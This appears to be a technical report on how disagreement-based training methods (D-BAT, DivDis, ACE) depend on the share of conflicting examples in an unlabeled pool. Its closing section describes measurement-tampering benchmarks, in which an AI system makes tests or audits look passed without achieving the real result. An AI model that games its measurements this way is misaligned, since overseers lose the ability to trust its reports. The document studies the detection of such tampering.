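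The evidence that D-BAT fails at intermediate ratios therefore comes from the experiments, where predictions are soft and both losses are finite. As r rose from 0 to 0.5, the second linear head turned gradually from 90° towards 180°. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to the pool being a finite sample, but I doubt that is the main reason. With 5,000 pool points at r = 0.25, some agreeing points would lie so close to the horizontal axis that only a line within about a degree of 180° could avoid agreeing on them. Soft predictions seem a more likely cause, because they allow training to reduce errors on one set by accepting some on the other.

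The result also holds for a small network with three layers of width 40. D-BAT again found the intended concept only at r = 0, and it misclassified source data at r = 0.25 and r = 0.5. DivDis-Seq's predictions did not conflict with the source labels in this way.

### How large a weight overrides the labels

Benoit and colleagues say that D-BAT reaches the 180° solution in practice if α is large enough. A short calculation, not in their paper, gives an idea of how large α must be.

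With two classes, disagreeing with a confident classifier means fitting the opposite label. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note this for their own disagreement loss, and it is also true of the D-BAT loss when the first head is certain. The second head is therefore in effect training on the wrong label for an agreeing pool example, while also training on the right label for any similar examples in the source data.

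Suppose that the agreeing pool examples have the same distribution as the source data, and that the head is flexible enough to choose its prediction freely. Let m be the mix rate and q the probability that the head gives to the right label on these examples. The right label has a total weight of 1 and the wrong label a weight of α(1 − m), so the head minimizes

−log q − α(1 − m) · log(1 − q),

which gives q = 1 / (1 + α(1 − m)).

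The head keeps the right label as long as α(1 − m) is below 1, where m is the mix rate. At a mix rate of 0.5, α must be below 2. With α = 0.1, the head gives the right label a probability of 95%. With α = 5, that probability is only 29%, so the head gets the example wrong.

The two research groups worked on opposite sides of this threshold. In their image experiments, Benoit and colleagues set α to 5 for D-BAT to see what happens when training fully optimizes disagreement. Pagliardini and colleagues never set α above 1, which keeps α(1 − m) below 1 at any mix rate above zero.

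DivDis-Seq behaves differently under the same assumptions. At mix rates below 0.5, its second head can reduce the mutual information by becoming less sure about agreeing examples, but only until the expected disagreement reaches half the pool. The head therefore never gives the wrong label a probability above (0.5 − m) / (1 − m), which is 0.44 at a mix rate of 0.1 and below one half at any mix rate above zero. Even with a very large weight on the DivDis loss, this idealized head would be unsure about cows on grass but still classify them as cows.

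### The D-BAT theorem and its pool

The theorem about color and shape that Pagliardini and colleagues proved for D-BAT supports a more favorable conclusion. Its exact statement concerns combinations of a color C, a shape S and a label Y, each equal to 0 or 1. All three are equal in the source data, and the pool is uniform over the combinations that never occur there. If the first head uses color alone, the theorem states that the second will use shape alone:

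P₂(Y = 1 | c, s) = s.

Read literally, the theorem uses a different pool from its proof. The theorem's pool contains the six of eight combinations that never occur in the source data. Two of these six have matching color and shape with the opposite label. The heads don't receive pool labels, so these two are equivalent to ordinary agreeing examples, and the pool has a mix rate of two thirds. The proof averages the disagreement loss over conflicting inputs only, which is the pool with a mix rate of 1 described in the previous section.

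The theorem's conclusion still holds despite this mismatch because the proof also requires the second head to give the same answers as the first on all source data. In this two-dimensional case, every agreeing pool example is identical to some source example, so the second head must agree with the first there too. Those examples therefore add the same amount to the loss of every permitted head. (The amount is infinite for heads that are completely certain, but finite for heads that are, for instance, 99% confident.) Permitted heads differ only on the conflicting inputs, where the loss is lowest when the head follows shape. The same reasoning works at any mix rate above zero.

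At a mix rate of 0.5, D-BAT finds the intended concept according to the theorem's reasoning, but the opposite of the unintended concept according to Proposition 1. The results differ because the theorem requires the head to always fit the source labels, whereas the proposition allows disagreement to override them. Actual training lies between the two, and α determines which it resembles more. By the formula above, a flexible head would keep the right labels on the pool exactly as the theorem describes it for any α below 3.

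One experiment in the D-BAT paper supports the view that the pool can contain many agreeing examples. Pagliardini and colleagues built images that each combined a handwritten digit with an item of clothing. The two matched perfectly in the source data, but the digit was random in the pool, so the mix rate was about 0.5. The better D-BAT head classified the clothing with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for ERM. D-BAT's disagreement loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1, so the source labels probably account for much of this result.

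### Low mix rates under a hard constraint

Benoit and colleagues conclude that DivDis-Seq finds the intended concept only when the pool is balanced, at a mix rate of 0.5. This is correct for the mix rates their formula covers, from 0.5 to 1. But pools collected in deployment may well have lower mix rates, where the same task gives a different result if the source labels act as a hard constraint. The argument for this is original to this report.

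If the second head has to label every source point correctly, and the source points densely cover both agreeing quarters, the angle of its line must be between 0° and 90°. Every such line agrees with the first head on all the agreeing pool points, so no artificial disagreement is possible. The share of the pool on which the heads disagree, d, grows from zero at 0° to the mix rate m at 90°.

The mutual information is 1 − H(d), where H is the binary entropy from the previous section. It falls as d rises from 0 to 0.5. So if m is above zero and at most 0.5, the second head's mutual information is lowest at 90°, and DivDis-Seq finds the intended concept. At a mix rate of 0.1, a copy of the first head scores 1 bit, the diagonal scores 0.71 and the intended concept scores 0.53, which is far from zero but the lowest that any permitted line can reach.

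To reach zero, the heads would have to disagree on half the pool. The line would have to turn about 42° past the vertical, where it would mislabel 44% of the source points.

The argument also applies to ordinary DivDis. Two permitted lines disagree most when one is at 0° and the other at 90°, so the best pair is the two concepts at any mix rate above zero and up to 0.5. Under the same constraint, D-BAT finds the intended concept at every mix rate above zero because more disagreement always lowers its loss.

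In the cow and camel task, this means that a head that must call the source cows on grass "cow" cannot call the pool cows on grass "camel" if it cannot treat the two sets of photographs differently. A low mix rate alone is then not an obstacle. If DivDis or D-BAT fails on such a pool, something else must also have gone wrong. The weight on disagreement may be too large, there may be too few examples, or the pool photographs may look different from the source photographs, which weakens the source labels' influence on them.

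### How well the labels restrain a flexible network

A line through the center has only one adjustable number, so a few labels are enough to fix it. With 500 source points, the line could typically turn only about a quarter of a degree past the vertical before it mislabeled one of them. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers, so it can fit the label of each source photograph and still give a different answer on a similar photograph in the pool.

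Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Perturbations* how the number of source examples matters. Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier on n source examples, then searches for other classifiers that match the first on the source data but disagree with it on n unlabeled test examples. It declines to label any input on which they disagree. The search repeats each source example many times, so one mistake on the source data outweighs anything the algorithm could gain from disagreement on the test examples, which in effect makes the source labels a hard constraint.

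Rejectron provably rejects only a small share of new inputs from the source distribution, at most on the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. These rejections correspond to artificial disagreement on inputs that resemble the source data. For lines through the center of the square, d is 2, so a few hundred examples make the bound small. For a network that could fit any labeling of its training set, d is at least n, so the bound gives no protection.

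The length of training matters too. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, train an ensemble to recognize images of unfamiliar classes. Each network fits the source labels and also fits one artificial label to every image in the unlabeled pool, with a different label for each network. The networks should disagree on the unfamiliar images but agree on the familiar ones, where the artificial label usually contradicts the source data.

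In a test on photographs of house numbers, with the digits 0 to 4 as familiar classes and 5 to 9 as unfamiliar ones, a network fitted the artificial label on unfamiliar digits first and on familiar digits much later. Țifrea and colleagues stop training when accuracy on held-out source data begins to fall, which in this test happened after seven epochs (passes through the training data). Without early stopping, the ensemble also disagrees on familiar images. Țifrea and colleagues prove a version of this result for two-layer networks on clustered data in which only a limited share of examples have wrong labels.

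This is encouraging for DivDis and D-BAT because it suggests that source labels restrain even a large network for a while. But the evidence is indirect. The unfamiliar digits are foreign examples, which may be easier to separate from the source data than a cow on sand is. In some of the other experiments, the source data had 40,000 labeled images and the pool had only 5,000 familiar ones, so the correct labels greatly outnumbered the artificial ones.

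Rosenfeld and Garg measured how much the second classifier's freedom matters. To bound a network's error on new data, they train a second classifier, the critic, to match the network on source data and disagree with it on the pool. The rate of disagreement, with some corrections, is an upper bound on the error. Across their image datasets, the bound differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average when the critic used all the network's internal features, and by 15 points when it used only the network's final class scores. These figures exclude networks trained to make source and pool look alike. Both critics were linear, and both bounds included the same allowance for sampling error. The critic with more features thus disagreed with the network much more often than the network was wrong.

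If a head can tell pool examples from source examples, the source labels don't constrain its predictions on the pool at all. It can follow the labels on the source data and disagree with the other head on the pool, without learning a second concept. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to promote diverse features when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning those features.

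Too much weight on disagreement is the easiest of these causes to test, since a user can lower α. Benoit and colleagues tried this on images that pair a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Larger values of α generally gave better accuracy, and accuracy still depended on the mix even with the best α for each pool. Too much weight on disagreement therefore cannot fully explain the dependence, at least in those experiments.

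## Measured accuracy as the mix changes

Benoit et al. and Daniels et al. each trained disagreement methods many times on the same source data while changing the mix of the pool. Both found that DivDis does best when about half of the pool is conflicting and that D-BAT does best when all of it is. Changing the mix shifts accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on images that join a digit to a photograph of a vehicle. On photographs of faces, moving between mix rates of 0.5 and 1 changes accuracy by less than two points.

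### Changing only the pairs

Most of the experiments by Benoit and colleagues use two-part images. MNIST-CIFAR is the digit-and-photograph task from earlier sections, and MNIST-FashionMNIST replaces the car with a coat and the truck with a dress. The photograph determines the correct label, and the digit is the unintended concept.

To build a pool, the researchers shuffle equal numbers of digits and photographs. They join a chosen share in the same pattern as the source data and the rest in the opposite pattern. At a mix rate of 0.25, a quarter of the images show a zero with a truck or a one with a car. Only the pairing changes between pools. The classes stay roughly balanced, so the mix rate at which the DivDis loss is proper is 0.5 in every pool.

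The test set consists of held-out images and always has a mix rate of 0.5. Test accuracy is therefore the average of a head's accuracy on agreeing images and its accuracy on conflicting ones:

| What the head does | Agreeing images | Conflicting images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the photograph | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the digit | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Contradicts the digit every time | 0% | 100% | 50% |
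| Follows the photograph on half the conflicts | 100% | 50% | 75% |

This measure cannot distinguish a D-BAT head that has learned nothing new from one that has learned to contradict the other head everywhere, because both score 50%.

Benoit and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever head does best. This keeps mistakes in the second stage from obscuring the first, but a user who has to choose a head with a few labels can at best match these scores. The scores also ignore the other head, so a method that finds the vehicle concept but learns the digit concept badly scores as well as one that finds both, although a person looking for ambiguity would want to see both.

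### Opposite peaks on the two-part images

On both datasets, D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 1, while DivDis and its sequential variant, DivDis-Seq, were most accurate at 0.5. Below 0.5, every method lost accuracy as conflicting images became rarer. At a mix rate of 0, they should all score about 50%, because the pool then has the same complete spurious correlation as the source data.

The drop of up to 30 points comes from MNIST-CIFAR, but Benoit and colleagues do not state which two mix rates it compares. A method that reaches about 80% on its best pool would lose 30 points by falling to chance, so the comparison may include pools with hardly any conflicting images. The drop therefore does not necessarily show how much accuracy D-BAT loses on a pool that suits DivDis, or DivDis on a pool that suits D-BAT.

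Results from the methods' own developers, who chose the settings, suggest that D-BAT can be nearly as accurate as DivDis even at a mix rate of 0.5, which should favor DivDis. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on digit-and-vehicle images with a pool in which the digit was random, so the mix rate was 0.5. The better head reached 73.3%, compared with 50.0% for ERM. Lee and colleagues report just over 75% for DivDis with a similar pool.

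The pattern remained when Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight on disagreement for each pool, so the large weights (50 for both versions of DivDis) do not explain it. They chose the best weights using labeled validation images at a mix rate of 0.5, which is more help than a real user would have.

Adding heads did not remove the pattern either. For D-BAT with two classes, a short calculation that is not in the paper gives one reason. Suppose two heads already disagree confidently about an image, and a third gives "car" a probability of p. Its combined disagreement loss against the other two is proportional to

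−log p − log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is one half. The third head is pushed toward uncertainty on the very images where the first two have separated the concepts. Where the first two agree, it is pushed toward the opposite answer, which is artificial disagreement if the concepts agree there too.

Results on Waterbirds-CC, the version of Waterbirds with a complete spurious correlation, are consistent with this. D-BAT scored 57.1% on the worst combination of bird and background whether it had two, three, four or five heads. DivDis scored between 48.4% and 51.7%, with no upward trend as heads were added. These runs tested whether extra heads could make up for a less suitable network, and did not vary the mix rate. Benoit and colleagues also tried DivDis with as many as 64 heads, and accuracy fell.

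### A smaller effect on faces

Benoit and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA-CC, a version of CelebA in which gender always predicts hair color in the source data. They measured the average test accuracy of D-BAT and DivDis-Seq:

| Mix rate of the pool | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method is most accurate at the mix rate the theory predicts. However, when the rate falls from 1 to 0.5, D-BAT loses only 1.8 points and DivDis-Seq gains only 1.3. When it falls from 0.5 to 0, D-BAT loses 8.2 points and DivDis-Seq loses 12.9. On this dataset, having plenty of conflicting examples mattered far more than having the right proportion of them. DivDis-Seq also matched D-BAT at a mix rate of 1, so a user who knew only that the rate was between 0.5 and 1 could have chosen DivDis-Seq without losing accuracy.

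Part of the explanation may be that accuracy had less room to improve. With no conflicting examples in the pool, both methods scored about 74%, whereas a head that used only gender would score 50% on a test set with a mix rate of 0.5. Either the networks were already partly using hair color, or the test set contained more agreeing faces than conflicting ones.

Class imbalance may matter too, because it weakens the penalty that the DivDis loss puts on a high mix rate. Three mix rates are also too few to locate a peak. If these pools had the class shares that Daniels and colleagues report for CelebA, DivDis should do best near a mix rate of 0.75, which lies between two of the rates in the table.

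### Six datasets at five mix rates

In a broader test, Daniels and colleagues compared DivDis, D-BAT and ERM with two versions of ACE. One version assumes that at least 10% of the pool is conflicting (ACE 0.1), and the other assumes at least 50% (ACE 0.5). They trained two heads with each method at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, using three random seeds per setting.

Three of the six datasets are simple and balanced:

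- Toy Grid has points in four tight clusters, one in each quarter of a square.
- FMNIST-MNIST joins a digit to a picture of a top or a bottom.
- CIFAR-MNIST joins a digit to a car or a truck.

The other three are Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a version of MultiNLI-CC with two classes instead of three. In all three, one kind of conflicting example is more common than the other. In Waterbirds at a mix rate of 0.5, for example, land birds on water make up 40% of the pool and water birds on land only 10%.

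Their main score differs from the one Benoit and colleagues used. They measure how accurately one head reproduces the intended concept and the other reproduces the unintended one, average the two accuracies, and subtract ERM's score. They use test labels, which a user would not have, to decide which head goes with which concept. This score suits concept detection better than scoring the best head alone, because a method has to find both concepts to do well.

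Across all six datasets, the results mostly follow the conditions under which each loss is proper:

- DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and got worse on either side.
- D-BAT did best at 1.0 and got worse below it. Its median score was low at every mix rate.
- ACE 0.1 beat every other method at 0.1, then declined as the mix rate rose.
- ACE 0.5 beat every other method at 0.5 and above, and did poorly at lower rates.

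ACE 0.1 declines even though its assumed bound holds at all five mix rates, because a low bound leaves most of the pool unconstrained. ACE 0.1 trains on six or seven of the 64 pool examples in each batch. At a mix rate of 1.0, the other 57 or 58 are also conflicting, but the loss doesn't require the heads to disagree on them. ACE 0.5 selects too many examples when conflicts are rare. At a mix rate of 0.1, it selects about 32 per batch, but only about six of the 64 are conflicting.

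Daniels and colleagues do not specify whether the test set keeps a fixed mix or changes along with the pool. If it changes, and both ERM heads follow the unintended concept, their average score at a mix rate of m is 1 − m/2. The largest possible gain over ERM is then m/2, which is 5 points at a mix rate of 0.1 and 50 points at 1.0. Some of D-BAT's rise as the mix rate approaches 1.0 could come from this larger possible gain, although Benoit and colleagues found the same peak with a fixed test set. The declines of DivDis and ACE 0.1 at high mix rates would be more striking, since they happened even as the possible gain grew.

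### Differences between the datasets

Some individual results fit the theory less well than the overall averages do. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis reproduced the intended concept more accurately than the unintended one. Both concepts fit the source labels perfectly, and ERM tends to learn the unintended one, so one would expect the unintended concept to be easier to recover. A benchmark that scores only the intended concept would not show the lower accuracy on the unintended one.

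Daniels and colleagues think D-BAT's low median probably comes from datasets in which neither concept is much simpler than the other, so its first head learns a blend of the two. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where some source examples break the correlation, and gave one head bird labels and the other background labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

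On the three realistic datasets, ACE 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the combination of the two concepts where a classifier is least accurate. ACE 0.5 did well even at mix rates of 0.1 and 0.25, where its assumed bound is too high and its loss is not proper. Setting the bound too high therefore seems to hurt accuracy less on realistic data than the proof would suggest, at least for the intended concept.

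This may be partly because the bound rises gradually during training, so ACE 0.5 spends part of its training with a bound below 0.5. When Daniels and colleagues used the full bound from the start, ACE 0.5 did much worse at low mix rates, while ACE 0.1 changed only modestly. ACE also worked better on the balanced datasets when it ranked disagreements in each direction separately, and on the unbalanced ones when it ranked both directions together. The researchers used the better option for each group of datasets in their main results.

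### Comparing one method with another

The evidence is stronger for the shape of each method's curve than for the ranking of the methods. The two experiments used different networks, scores and versions of the data, and both found that DivDis peaks at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. This agreement is the closest thing to a replication, because a brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats either experiment.

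The ranking comes only from Daniels and colleagues, who are proposing ACE and describe it as "patent pending". Several of their choices may have put D-BAT at a disadvantage. They trained image models for five epochs, but because D-BAT needs two separate networks, they gave each network half the epochs and half the batch size. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on Waterbirds for 300 epochs. The weight on disagreement was also 0.15 in the ACE study and 0.0001 in the D-BAT paper, although the two groups used different optimizers and Daniels and colleagues removed the exceptions from the source data.

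Tuning is a related concern because Daniels and colleagues chose one weight per dataset at its default mix rate, usually near 0.5, and used it for all five rates. They say the best settings changed little between rates in early experiments, but elsewhere in the paper they expect D-BAT's best weight to depend on the mix rate.

Scores on the ordinary version of Waterbirds allow a rough check against the original papers:

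| Method and measure | Original paper | ACE study |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, average accuracy | 86.0% | 84.7% |
| D-BAT, average accuracy | 88.7% | 60.2% |
| DivDis, worst-group accuracy | 81.0% to 85.6% | 67.7% |
| ACE 0.5, worst-group accuracy | – | 70.9% |

The ERM figure in the middle column comes from the D-BAT paper. The ERM results in that paper and the ACE study are close, but D-BAT does far worse in the ACE study than Pagliardini and colleagues reported, and its accuracy there varies by about 19 points between runs. DivDis also scores well below what Lee and colleagues reported, and their results are higher than those of ACE 0.5. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ACE, because Lee and colleagues tuned DivDis with labeled examples from the target data, which Daniels and colleagues deliberately avoided. Still, differences in training and tuning can evidently change accuracy by more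 than the gap between ACE 0.5 and DivDis.

### The pools behind the published scores

The original benchmarks for DivDis and D-BAT mostly used pools close to the rate at which DivDis does best:

| Benchmark | Intended concept | Unintended concept | Pool | Mix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | vehicle | digit | random pairs | 0.5 |
| MNIST-FashionMNIST | clothing | digit | random pairs | 0.5 |
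| Colored MNIST | digit | color | random colors, ten classes | 0.9 |
| Waterbirds-CC | bird | background | original validation set | 0.5 |
| CelebA-CC, four versions | one facial attribute | another attribute | original validation set | not reported |
| MultiNLI-CC | relation between sentences | negation words | original validation set | not reported |
| Chest X-rays | collapsed lung | chest drain | equal numbers with and without a drain | not reported |

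Daniels and colleagues describe the default mix rates of their own datasets, several of which they adapted from these, as "typically close to 0.5".

The pool in Waterbirds-CC is balanced because the dataset's creators placed half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation set, to make accuracy on unusual combinations easy to measure. Lee and colleagues then used the validation images, without their labels, as the pool. In the original training set, 240 of 4,795 images (5%) show a bird on the unusual background. A pool drawn from that distribution would have a mix rate of 0.05, one tenth of the benchmark's rate.

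DivDis therefore had a nearly ideal unlabeled pool when it reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, against 7.0% for ERM. This result shows that the method can separate the concepts when half of the pool is conflicting, but it is weak evidence about pools collected in ordinary use, where unusual combinations may be as rare as they were in the training set. The same caution applies to the MNIST-CIFAR score.

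Colored MNIST is easier for both methods than the two-class benchmarks. With ten digits and ten colors, random coloring matches digit and color one time in ten, so the mix rate is 0.9, close to D-BAT's ideal of 1. The two concepts are also independent, as DivDis assumes. D-BAT reached 90.2% with this pool, compared with 12.3% for ERM. The gap between the two methods' ideal pools shrinks as the number of classes grows, so results from two-class tasks may overstate how much the choice between them matters in tasks with more classes.

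The chest X-ray pool required information that a user might not have. Lee and colleagues selected images so that equal numbers had and lacked a drain, which is possible only if someone has already identified the drains. The resulting gain was small. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.)

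DivDis beat ERM on worst-group accuracy in three of the four CelebA tasks. In the fourth, with wavy hair as the intended concept and high cheekbones as the unintended one, DivDis scored 67.1% and ERM scored 71.9%. Lee and colleagues do not report the mix rates of these pools, so it is unclear whether an unfavorable mix caused the lower score. They used pairs such as an open mouth and lipstick, while the two later studies used hair color and gender, so the scores are not comparable.

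Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumors, is closer to ordinary use because the source images and the pool come from different hospitals and nobody adjusted the pool to a chosen mix. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when the pool consisted of unlabeled images from the test hospital. But Pagliardini and colleagues used a disagreement weight of one millionth, which does almost nothing to make the heads differ, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from disagreement.

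## When conflicting examples are rare

Unlabeled pools collected from ordinary use could easily have mix rates of 0.01 or 0.001, far below those of the benchmark pools. Disagreement methods can fail on such pools because conflicting examples seldom appear in training batches, because the disagreement loss rewards artificial disagreement, or because an ACE user has overestimated how many conflicting examples there are. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a larger batch contains more conflicting examples but does not change what the loss rewards.

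Daniels and colleagues tested no mix rate below 0.1 in their six-dataset comparison, so most of what we can say about lower rates comes from arithmetic rather than experiments.

### Batches without a conflicting example

Networks train on small random batches. The probability that a batch of 64 pool examples contains no conflicting examples is (1 − m)^64, where m is the mix rate.

| Mix rate | Average number per batch of 64 | Batches with none | Batch size for a 95% chance of at least one | Number in a pool of 10,000 |
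|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.1% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 53% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.064 | 94% | 2,995 | 10 |

The effect of an empty batch depends on the loss. D-BAT averages a separate term for each example, so empty batches add noise but do not change the average direction of training. DivDis and ACE evaluate the batch as a whole, so empty batches harm them more. With balanced classes, the correct pair of DivDis heads has a mutual information of 1 bit in an empty batch, the highest value possible with two classes. The heads can lower it only by disagreeing on examples where they should agree or by becoming less certain. ACE selects a fixed number of examples from every batch, so in an empty batch all its selections are wrong.

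Lee and colleagues note that smaller batches save time and memory. But with 16 examples per batch, 19% of batches would contain no conflicting examples even at a mix rate of 0.1. Daniels and colleagues describe a way to use larger batches without running out of memory. The computer first calculates predictions for the whole batch without storing what it needs for learning, then repeats the calculation in small portions and learns from each. With 512 examples per batch, only 0.6% of batches would contain no conflicting examples at a mix rate of 0.01.

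A larger pool helps by making the conflicting examples more varied. At a mix rate of 0.001, increasing the pool from 10,000 examples to a million raises the number of conflicting examples from 10 to 1,000, although 94% of batches of 64 still contain none. A flexible head could memorize ten photographs of cows on sand and answer differently only on those, but with a thousand varied photographs, a general rule such as classifying by animal is the easier way to disagree.

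Research on domain adaptation, which uses unlabeled examples to fit a classifier to a new setting, usually treats scarcity as having too few unlabeled examples in total. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) warn that a small unlabeled dataset gives unreliable estimates of how the new setting differs from the old one. Their method allows for this by training the classifier to handle small changes to the observed examples. By this measure, a pool of a million photographs would not count as small, even if only ten of them showed a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

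### Pressure to split agreeing examples

Suppose every batch did contain its fair share of conflicting examples. DivDis would still favor too much disagreement. In a balanced pool with a mix rate of 0.1, independent heads need artificial disagreements on at least four tenths of the pool, which means splitting 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%, of the agreeing examples. In general, the share is

(0.5 − m) / (1 − m).

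If the heads reached independence while disagreeing on every conflicting example, their disagreement rate on the other examples would rise only from 44% to almost 50% as the mix rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001. The share of useful disagreements, those on conflicting examples, would change more, from 20% at a mix rate of 0.1 to 2% at 0.01 and 0.2% at 0.001. For D-BAT heads that disagreed on the whole pool, the shares would be lower, at 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

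The incentive to move away from the correct pair also grows as the mix rate falls. Disagreeing on a further 1% of the pool lowers the correct pair's mutual information by about 0.03 bits at a mix rate of 0.1, and by about 0.06 bits at 0.01. The loss falls by the same amount whether the extra disagreements are on conflicting or agreeing examples, as long as the heads still divide the pool evenly between the classes.

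These figures describe the disagreement loss by itself, without the restraint that the source labels provide.

Unequal classes can also reduce the pressure on heads to split agreeing examples. At a mix rate of 0.1, two independent concepts with the class shares of the MultiNLI pool would conflict on only 21% of the pool. Heads that kept those class shares would have to split 12% of the agreeing examples, compared with 44% if the classes were equal. For CelebA, the corresponding figure is 33%.

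### A quota larger than the supply

ACE avoids this pressure if its assumed bound is low enough. The bound determines a quota, the number of examples ACE selects from each batch and trains the heads to disagree on.

Suppose the user sets a total bound of 0.1 but the true mix rate is 0.01. A batch of 64 then has a quota of six but contains only 0.64 conflicting examples on average. Even if the heads rank the examples perfectly, about nine in ten selections are wrong. A correct pair of heads with 99% confidence has a loss of about 4.6 nats on each wrong selection and an average of about 4.2 nats over all selected examples. If the bound held, that average would be 0.02 nats.

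ACE's quota limits the damage by requiring the heads to disagree on only about a tenth of the pool, which means splitting about 9% of the agreeing examples. DivDis would need to split 49% of them at the same mix rate. An overestimated bound of 0.1 may therefore do less harm than the DivDis loss, although no experiment has compared them at a mix rate this low.

ACE can also reinforce its early mistakes, because it trains the heads on their own predictions. If the heads happen to differ slightly on a dark photograph of a cow on grass, ACE may select it and increase the difference, which makes ACE more likely to select the photograph again. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this general risk of self-training. Gradually raising the bound reduces the risk, but the final quota can still be too large.

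Lowering the bound does not always solve the problem either. ACE rounds the quota down, so with a correct bound of 0.01 it selects no examples from a batch of 64, and training reduces to ERM. At that batch size, the smallest total bound that lets ACE select anything is 1/64, or about 0.016. With a bound of 0.01, ACE needs a batch of at least 100 to select an example, and 37% of batches that size would contain no conflicting example.

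### When one kind of conflict is almost absent

The mix rate can seem high enough even when one of the two groups of conflicting examples is nearly missing. In the CelebA pool with a mix rate of 0.5, for example, only 1% of examples are blond men, so 53% of batches of 64 contain none. At a mix rate of 0.1, blond men are 0.2% of the pool, and 88% of batches contain none.

The original Waterbirds training images have the same imbalance. According to Lee and colleagues, 56 of the 4,795 images show the rarer kind of conflict. In a pool with those proportions, 47% of batches would contain none of these images.

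One-sided rarity also limits what a pool can reveal, however large the batches are. Consider a pool with many cows on sand but no camels on grass, and a third rule that answers "cow" only for a cow on grass:

| Photograph | By animal | By background | "Cow" only for a cow on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | camel |
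| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel |

The background rule and the third rule give the same predictions on everything in this pool, so no disagreement loss can distinguish them. The animal rule likewise agrees on this pool with a rule that predicts "cow" for any cow and any animal on grass. Disagreement between the heads can still show that cows on sand are ambiguous, but their predictions for camels on grass are arbitrary. In CelebA, a head that appears to have learned hair color may recognize blond hair only in women.

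Separate ACE quotas for the two directions also work badly on such pools. With a total bound of 0.1 split evenly, ACE selects three examples per batch for the direction that should contain blond men. At a mix rate of 0.5, a batch contains 0.64 blond men on average, so about four in five of those selections are wrong.

A pooled quota, which ranks both directions together, avoids this problem. The average batch contains about 31 dark-haired women, more than enough to fill all six places.

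In the comparison by Daniels and colleagues, however, separate quotas did better on the three balanced datasets, probably because a pooled quota does not require disagreement in both directions. On a balanced pool, the first head could classify by the animal while the second answered "cow" only for a cow on grass. If there were enough cows on sand to fill the quota, this pair would have no disagreement loss, even though only the first head had learned a concept correctly. Separate quotas rule the pair out because they also require examples that only the second head calls "cow", and there are none.

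The comparison cannot confirm this explanation, because the three balanced datasets are also the three artificial ones. Users also face a difficult choice, because they cannot tell from the source data whether the two kinds of conflict are equally common in the pool.

### Tests with about one conflicting example in ten

Aligned AI, a company that partly funded the ACE study, built a benchmark called HappyFaces for low mix rates. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it, and the expression and word always match in the source data. The main score averages the accuracy of the two heads over mix rates from 0 to 30%. Aligned AI reported that its best method, then unpublished, scored 0.903 on this average and 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%.

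The baseline for these scores is 0.75, not 0.5, because that is the average for two heads that both rely on the word, classifying the text perfectly and the expressions at chance. The stated long-term aim is to detect an ambiguity from a single image, which would make the mix rate irrelevant.

Detecting measurement tampering, a problem from AI safety, is a harder test. Developers may judge an AI system's work with measurements, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. The system tampers when it makes the measurements look good without achieving the intended result. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a classifier can detect this. Each has a trusted set, where the measurements are always accurate, and an untrusted set, where they sometimes aren't. An example whose measurements are all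 positive is called a real positive if the system achieved the intended result and a fake positive if it didn't.

In Diamond in a Vault, each input is a short Python program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed contents. In one fake positive, the robber's code removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's code has overwritten the other two measurements. In Generated Stories, GPT-4 writes stories in which an AI system has a profit target and an auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines the transactions.

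This task matches the setup for disagreement methods. The trusted set is the source data, with a complete spurious correlation between "the result is real" and "all measurements are positive". The untrusted set is the pool, and the fake positives are its conflicting examples. These are the only kind of conflicting example, because tampering doesn't occur when the result is real. Daniels and colleagues therefore used only one of ACE's two directions. This also let them identify the heads in advance, since the head that tracks the real result should answer "no" when the heads disagree.

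They tested ACE with a bound of 0.1 and DivDis, each with eight random seeds. One simple baseline was a classifier trained on the trusted set, and the other was a model trained to predict the measurements. The strongest existing method, which Roger and colleagues call probing for evidence of tamper, trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal features to distinguish untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted examples. The score is the AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

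| | Diamond in a Vault | Generated Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | CodeGen-350M | Pythia-1B |
| Untrusted training examples | 20,000 | about 3,400 |
| Fake positives among them | 2,000 (10%) | about 500 (15%) |
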